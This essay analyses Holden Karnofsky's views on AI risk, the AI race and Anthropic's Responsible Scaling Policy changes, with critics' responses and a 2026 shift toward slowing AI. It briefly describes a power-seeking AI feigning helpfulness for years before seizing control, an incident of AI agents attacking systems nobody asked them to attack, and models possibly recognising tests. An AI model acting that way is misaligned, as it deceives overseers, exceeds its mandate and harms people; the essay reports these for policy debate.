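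Karnofsky's views have moved in a direction that suits his financial interests. In 2023 he thought it "a pretty reasonable take" that people in ordinary jobs at AI companies might do more harm than good by speeding up development. In 2025 he still called the question debatable, but said he had been making much of the case for helping a good AI company succeed commercially. This doesn't show that money changed his mind, since he had also watched Anthropic become a leading company while continuing its safety work, which he had once doubted was possible. But the shift is a reason to give more weight to the arguments of his that outsiders can check.

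### Is the AI race a coordination problem?

Critics of Anthropic say that a safety-minded company at the frontier speeds up the race, which could cancel out all the good its research does. Many of them see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if they all held back, but each does better by going ahead. On that view, even a well-meaning company adds to the problem by racing.

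Karnofsky rejects this description because he thinks too many developers don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may not care. He expects that if Anthropic withdrew, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit people who want to win. Even if everyone who shared his fears left AI development, he expects it would slow only slightly. He compares the situation to fighting tigers in the wilderness, which nobody would call a failure to cooperate.

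Wiblin suggested that the critics' picture was more accurate in 2019, when the field had fewer companies and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky agreed in part, but thought a slowdown then would have been modest, and less valuable because people knew less about how to use the extra time.

Even if Karnofsky is right about the other developers, that doesn't fully answer the critics, because a company can speed up AI by training better models and attracting investment whether or not its rivals would agree to stop. He concedes that progress would slow somewhat if safety-minded people stopped working on capabilities. Other things being equal, he would like it to slow, but he thinks losing their influence would be worse. The dispute is mostly about whether the safety gains outweigh the added speed, and he offers no estimate of either. He also relies on what industry figures have told him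 in private, which readers can't check. He admits he would be embarrassingly wrong if most of them secretly wanted to slow down.

### Success without dignity

Karnofsky gave humanity's handling of AI a score close to 0 out of 10, but he thought things might still turn out well. He calls this possibility "success without dignity", a play on Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase "death with dignity". Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expects humanity to lose but wants it to put up a good fight.

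In this scenario, developers first build AI that is roughly as capable as people. These systems may have some aims their makers dislike, but most don't try to take over, and fairly simple precautions stop those that might. People then put huge numbers of them to work on alignment, measuring risks, and ways to enforce agreements between rivals. A million such systems working at human speed for six months would do half a million years of human work. By the time much more capable AI arrived, people might know how to control it or have the political will to regulate it.

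Karnofsky had become more hopeful about this partly because AI had stayed near human level for longer than some people had predicted. He recalled charts on which AI would pass from "village idiot" to Einstein almost at once. He thought AI had clearly passed the village idiot level by about 2023, and researchers had since had two and a half years to study systems capable enough to be informative but not to take over. During that period at least, people learned more while there was still time to use what they learned, as his 2021 advice required.

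80,000 Hours summarises Karnofsky's odds of a good outcome as roughly 50/50 even if humanity remains reckless. In the conversation he sounded slightly more optimistic, saying that a happy ending was probable even if people did a horrible job, but he also insisted that people were taking far more risk than they should.

Wiblin objected that humanity has to survive several dangers, including people using AI to seize power, and that reckless groups may have an advantage in some of them. Karnofsky replied that helpful AI could work on all of these problems, and that the side with most of the resources usually wins.

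The pessimists around Yudkowsky reject his starting point. They expect a capable AI to pursue its goals ruthlessly unless its makers get those goals almost exactly right. As Karnofsky understands them, safety work achieves almost nothing until it passes a critical threshold, so a collection of easy improvements might not help at all. Karnofsky said he had tried hard to understand this view and failed. He thinks an AI could be like most people, with flawed aims but no desire to control the world.

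But he also described a strategy that would make his evidence misleading. An AI that wanted power could be helpful and honest for years, while people trusted it with more and more of the economy, and try to take power only once nobody could stop it.

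## Conditional commitments and the case for slowing AI sooner

Karnofsky also wanted AI companies to decide in advance what they would do if their models became dangerous. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model gains a specific capability. The idea follows a similar pattern to *Call to Vigilance*, because a company can prepare to slow down without first deciding whether slowing down is right. Karnofsky doesn't present it as an application of that essay, however.

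### How an if-then commitment works

Suppose a test shows that a model could help someone with modest skills make a biological weapon. The company must then add filters that block such help and better protect the model's weights from theft. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky added that the company would, if necessary, delay developing or deploying the model until the safeguards were ready.

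Karnofsky argued in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that conditional pausing could attract much wider support than an immediate pause. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help with such weapons can still accept the promise, because they expect the company will never have to act on it. He hoped that wide agreement would make good regulation easier to pass.

A careful company might stop, however, while its rivals continue. Karnofsky's 2024 proposal therefore allowed an escape clause, letting a company drop its commitments if a competitor without them was close to building more capable models. METR, which developed the idea of Responsible Scaling Policies with him in 2023, wanted any company using such a clause to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), quotes a similar clause from the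 second version of Anthropic's policy. Under that clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, but it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

### What Karnofsky changed at Anthropic

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before Karnofsky worked there. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause.

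In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, Karnofsky (2026) takes significant responsibility for the change. He had pushed for it since February 2025 and led the work on the new policy. He says he mainly wanted to fix design flaws, and denies that a sudden rise in danger or a recent loss of hope in regulation prompted the change.

Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked best on jailbreaks, the tricks that Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop. Anthropic had promised strong resistance to jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons. To keep that promise, staff had to invent a good filter, run it cheaply on every relevant request, deal with customers whose harmless questions it blocked, and get partner companies to use it too. He believes the teams involved wouldn't have cooperated so well without a public goal, though he isn't sure the result justified all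 the effort.

The policy's effect on security was more mixed. It led Anthropic to expand its security work, but also to concentrate on a few measures, such as limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required the company to stop a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing a model.

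The next set of safeguards was much harder to achieve. Most people understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once models could greatly speed up AI research or help state weapons programmes. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach those capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026) cites a RAND report that calls the strongest standard of protection for model weights "currently not possible".

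### The grey zone

A commitment that depends on a test works only if the test gives a clear result. Karnofsky says a company is in a "grey zone" when it can no longer show that the risk is low but can't convince others that it is high. Anthropic entered the grey zone in May 2025. It could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological weapons was low, so it switched on its stricter safeguards against them. Karnofsky says that more than nine months later, even after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

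Anthropic explains why the uncertainty is hard to remove. Its models pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, but passing them doesn't establish that a novice could make a weapon. Laboratory trials provide better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This is a serious problem for both the 2021 advice and the policy, which rely on people learning enough while they can still act.

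Karnofsky thinks a company that paused alone in the grey zone would probably look alarmist, and governments might take its later warnings less seriously. He once supported METR's idea that a company using an escape clause would openly declare an immediate catastrophic danger. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect that companies would cross a single line early enough to prevent serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments.

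The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to reach convenient conclusions. If staff decided that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop training new models. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but outsiders can't easily check. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Pressure is most dangerous in such cases, because the evidence could support more than one answer.

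A commenter called aysja thought Karnofsky had drawn the wrong lesson. If commercial pressure can distort a company's view of risk, aysja argued, that is a reason to doubt that the company can govern itself, and removing its promise to pause leaves it freer to release an unsafe model. Karnofsky replied that he meant psychological pressure, not orders from executives, and that people often find it hard to admit they were wrong even when bad governance isn't the cause. His reply doesn't remove the worry, because although staff may describe the danger more honestly when nothing drastic follows from it, their description protects people only if someone acts on it.

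In general, Karnofsky thinks a rigid commitment makes sense when a company can specify one that is robustly good. A promise can make it harder for the company to do the wrong thing later, or the right thing if the promise is badly chosen. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, and has a private document describing them. He won't turn the document into a commitment because so much depends on the politics of the time and on who would find the evidence persuasive. In 2021 he was similarly cautious about taking action, and he now applies that caution to promises about future action.

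### Goals and reports in place of a promise to pause

Under the new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its industry-wide recommendations would require developers to make a strong case that their most capable models are safe. Karnofsky compares this to how the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, since companies could choose their methods but would have to show that the risks were low. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet all these recommendations if its competitors don't.

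The company publishes its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on. Karnofsky wanted the goals to be ambitious but achievable, and compares this to running a faster five kilometres by aiming for a personal record instead of a world record. Missing a goal no longer means halting development, so he relies on embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews to motivate staff. He admits it is an open question whether these will motivate them as strongly as the threat of a halt.

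There is some early evidence that commitments like these can be kept. Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched or beat everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished on 6 October, almost three months early. But Anthropic had expected to succeed, and it didn't have to delay a profitable model to do so. A goal that became expensive to keep would be a better test.

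Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering both the models it sells and those it uses internally. They describe what the models can do, how they might cause harm, and which safeguards are in place. In the August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and lists reasons it might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. The policy requires outside experts to review these reports only above a very high capability level, although Anthropic began trial reviews earlier. Karnofsky says the company has little experience of such reviews, and that finding qualified reviewers without conflicts of interest is hard. Outside review addresses the pressure he described more directly than any other part of the policy, so requiring it so late is a significant weakness.

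Anthropic has kept revising the policy. In version 3.1, it stated more clearly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, power to approve the outside reviewers and request a review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and keeps the same main parts: industry recommendations, a roadmap and Risk Reports.

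### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky says that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, but accepts that the company is responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in a comment under Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He says that when he warned them that no company could protect its models from state-backed hackers on the policy's schedule, they dismissed the warning and told him that Anthropic would pause if it failed.

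Habryka's best evidence is a public exchange with Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and suggested that the critic hadn't read it. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had only been describing the text at the time. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, changes its privacy policy, and then shares them. Users would reasonably feel that the site had broken its promise, even if it had followed its rules.

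Mowshowitz draws the same conclusion, and argues that Anthropic should have said plainly if its promise depended on what rivals did. He thinks anger at broken promises was what mainly enforced the old policy, so he finds it odd for Karnofsky to treat that anger as a reason to make fewer promises. Mowshowitz still thinks it was better to announce the change than to break the commitment quietly later. Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held accountable for adopting it.

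The evidence supports them on the main point, because the old wording and the employees' statements gave people good reason to expect a pause, even though a careful reader could have found the exceptions. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, admits that he and others used poor judgement in presenting the policy. Neither Thomas nor Habryka blames Karnofsky for this, and both describe his position as consistent. Karnofsky's caution about rigid promises may well be right, but it is also a reason for companies to be clearer about how little they are promising.

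### The case that preparation used up the time

Habryka's larger complaint is that people in AI safety spent years on this approach. As he tells it, in about 2023 they could either tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and ask for rules to slow it, or develop tests and conditional promises that would take effect only once AI became dangerous. He estimates that about 60% of the field's talent and funding went to the second plan. He concluded that "if-then commitments are dead" because companies had abandoned or weakened the promises, governments hadn't adopted them as law, and the tests had never given clear enough results to trigger action.

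Habryka would have preferred measures that affect companies immediately, such as legal liability for harm caused by AI, taxes on AI chips, or a halt to building data centres. He points to SB 1047, a California bill that would have introduced some liability and didn't depend on tests of dangerous capabilities, as the closest anyone came to success. Above all, he wanted people to tell policymakers directly that AI might cause human extinction. He thinks policymakers who seriously consider this usually want to prevent superintelligence, and can then choose among many ways to slow its development.

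Karnofsky replied that people had far less political will to slow AI than he had hoped, and that this counted even more against calls to pause immediately. He had seen almost no support for limiting the size of training runs. Testing for dangerous capabilities and adding matching safeguards had at least changed how companies behaved, which might make later laws easier to pass. His post also points out that governments are much more willing to require practices that companies already follow. Anthropic partly supports this, noting that California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. But none of these examples shows that a conditional promise can lead to a law that halts development when tests show danger, which was the more ambitious hope.

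Karnofsky also disputes what the policies were for. He says he wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a long voluntary pause was never a central aim. He adds that interest in testing began before if-then commitments and had other benefits, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither. Habryka's 60% figure is an impression, and he later lowered his estimate of the share of Anthropic's safety work that the policy drove to about 15–20%. If the true share was much smaller than he first thought, the field lost less by trying this approach.

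Karnofsky thinks a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point implied by Anthropic's first policy. The earlier pause, he argues, would have cut off chances to study more capable systems while hardly reducing the risk of catastrophe. Habryka replied that he wasn't defending a short pause in 2023 for its own sake. He would have put the ideal stopping point at about the level he expected AI to reach in early 2027, but thought earlier restrictions would have made it easier to stop then. So they disagree less about when a pause would be most useful than about how to make one possible.

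Another commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, objected to treating political will as something outside Anthropic's control. McInnis wrote that if competition was forcing the company to give up safeguards, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, should have been telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Pointing to the lack of public support does not easily answer this objection, because support depends partly on what well-known experts and companies ask for.

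### The turn towards slowing down in 2026

The leaders of several AI companies moved closer to the critics later that year. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing that progress. It asked for the option to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, but it also said that the world lacked the necessary tools. This supports part of Habryka's case, since people could have worked on those tools in 2023 even if a pause then would have achieved little.

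In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI. Amodei worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and was also troubled by an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Like Karnofsky, he thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He proposed giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and seeking agreements with authoritarian governments.

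Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposed laws to control the pace of development. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused general release of new frontier models. These decisions don't show what Karnofsky thinks of the proposed laws, but they bear on his February prediction that no leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like the RSP. Anthropic slowed down alone, but Amodei presented the delay as a new decision to hold the company to a higher standard, not as the result of an earlier promise.

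People disagree about whether the delay was significant. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post of the announcement, wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural break between training runs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland (2026) explains the group's reasoning in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The group expects more from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. It estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if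 the company continued the practice as progress accelerated.

The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China. It therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious about a deal. But if negotiations failed and China's government seemed determined to race regardless, the group would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.
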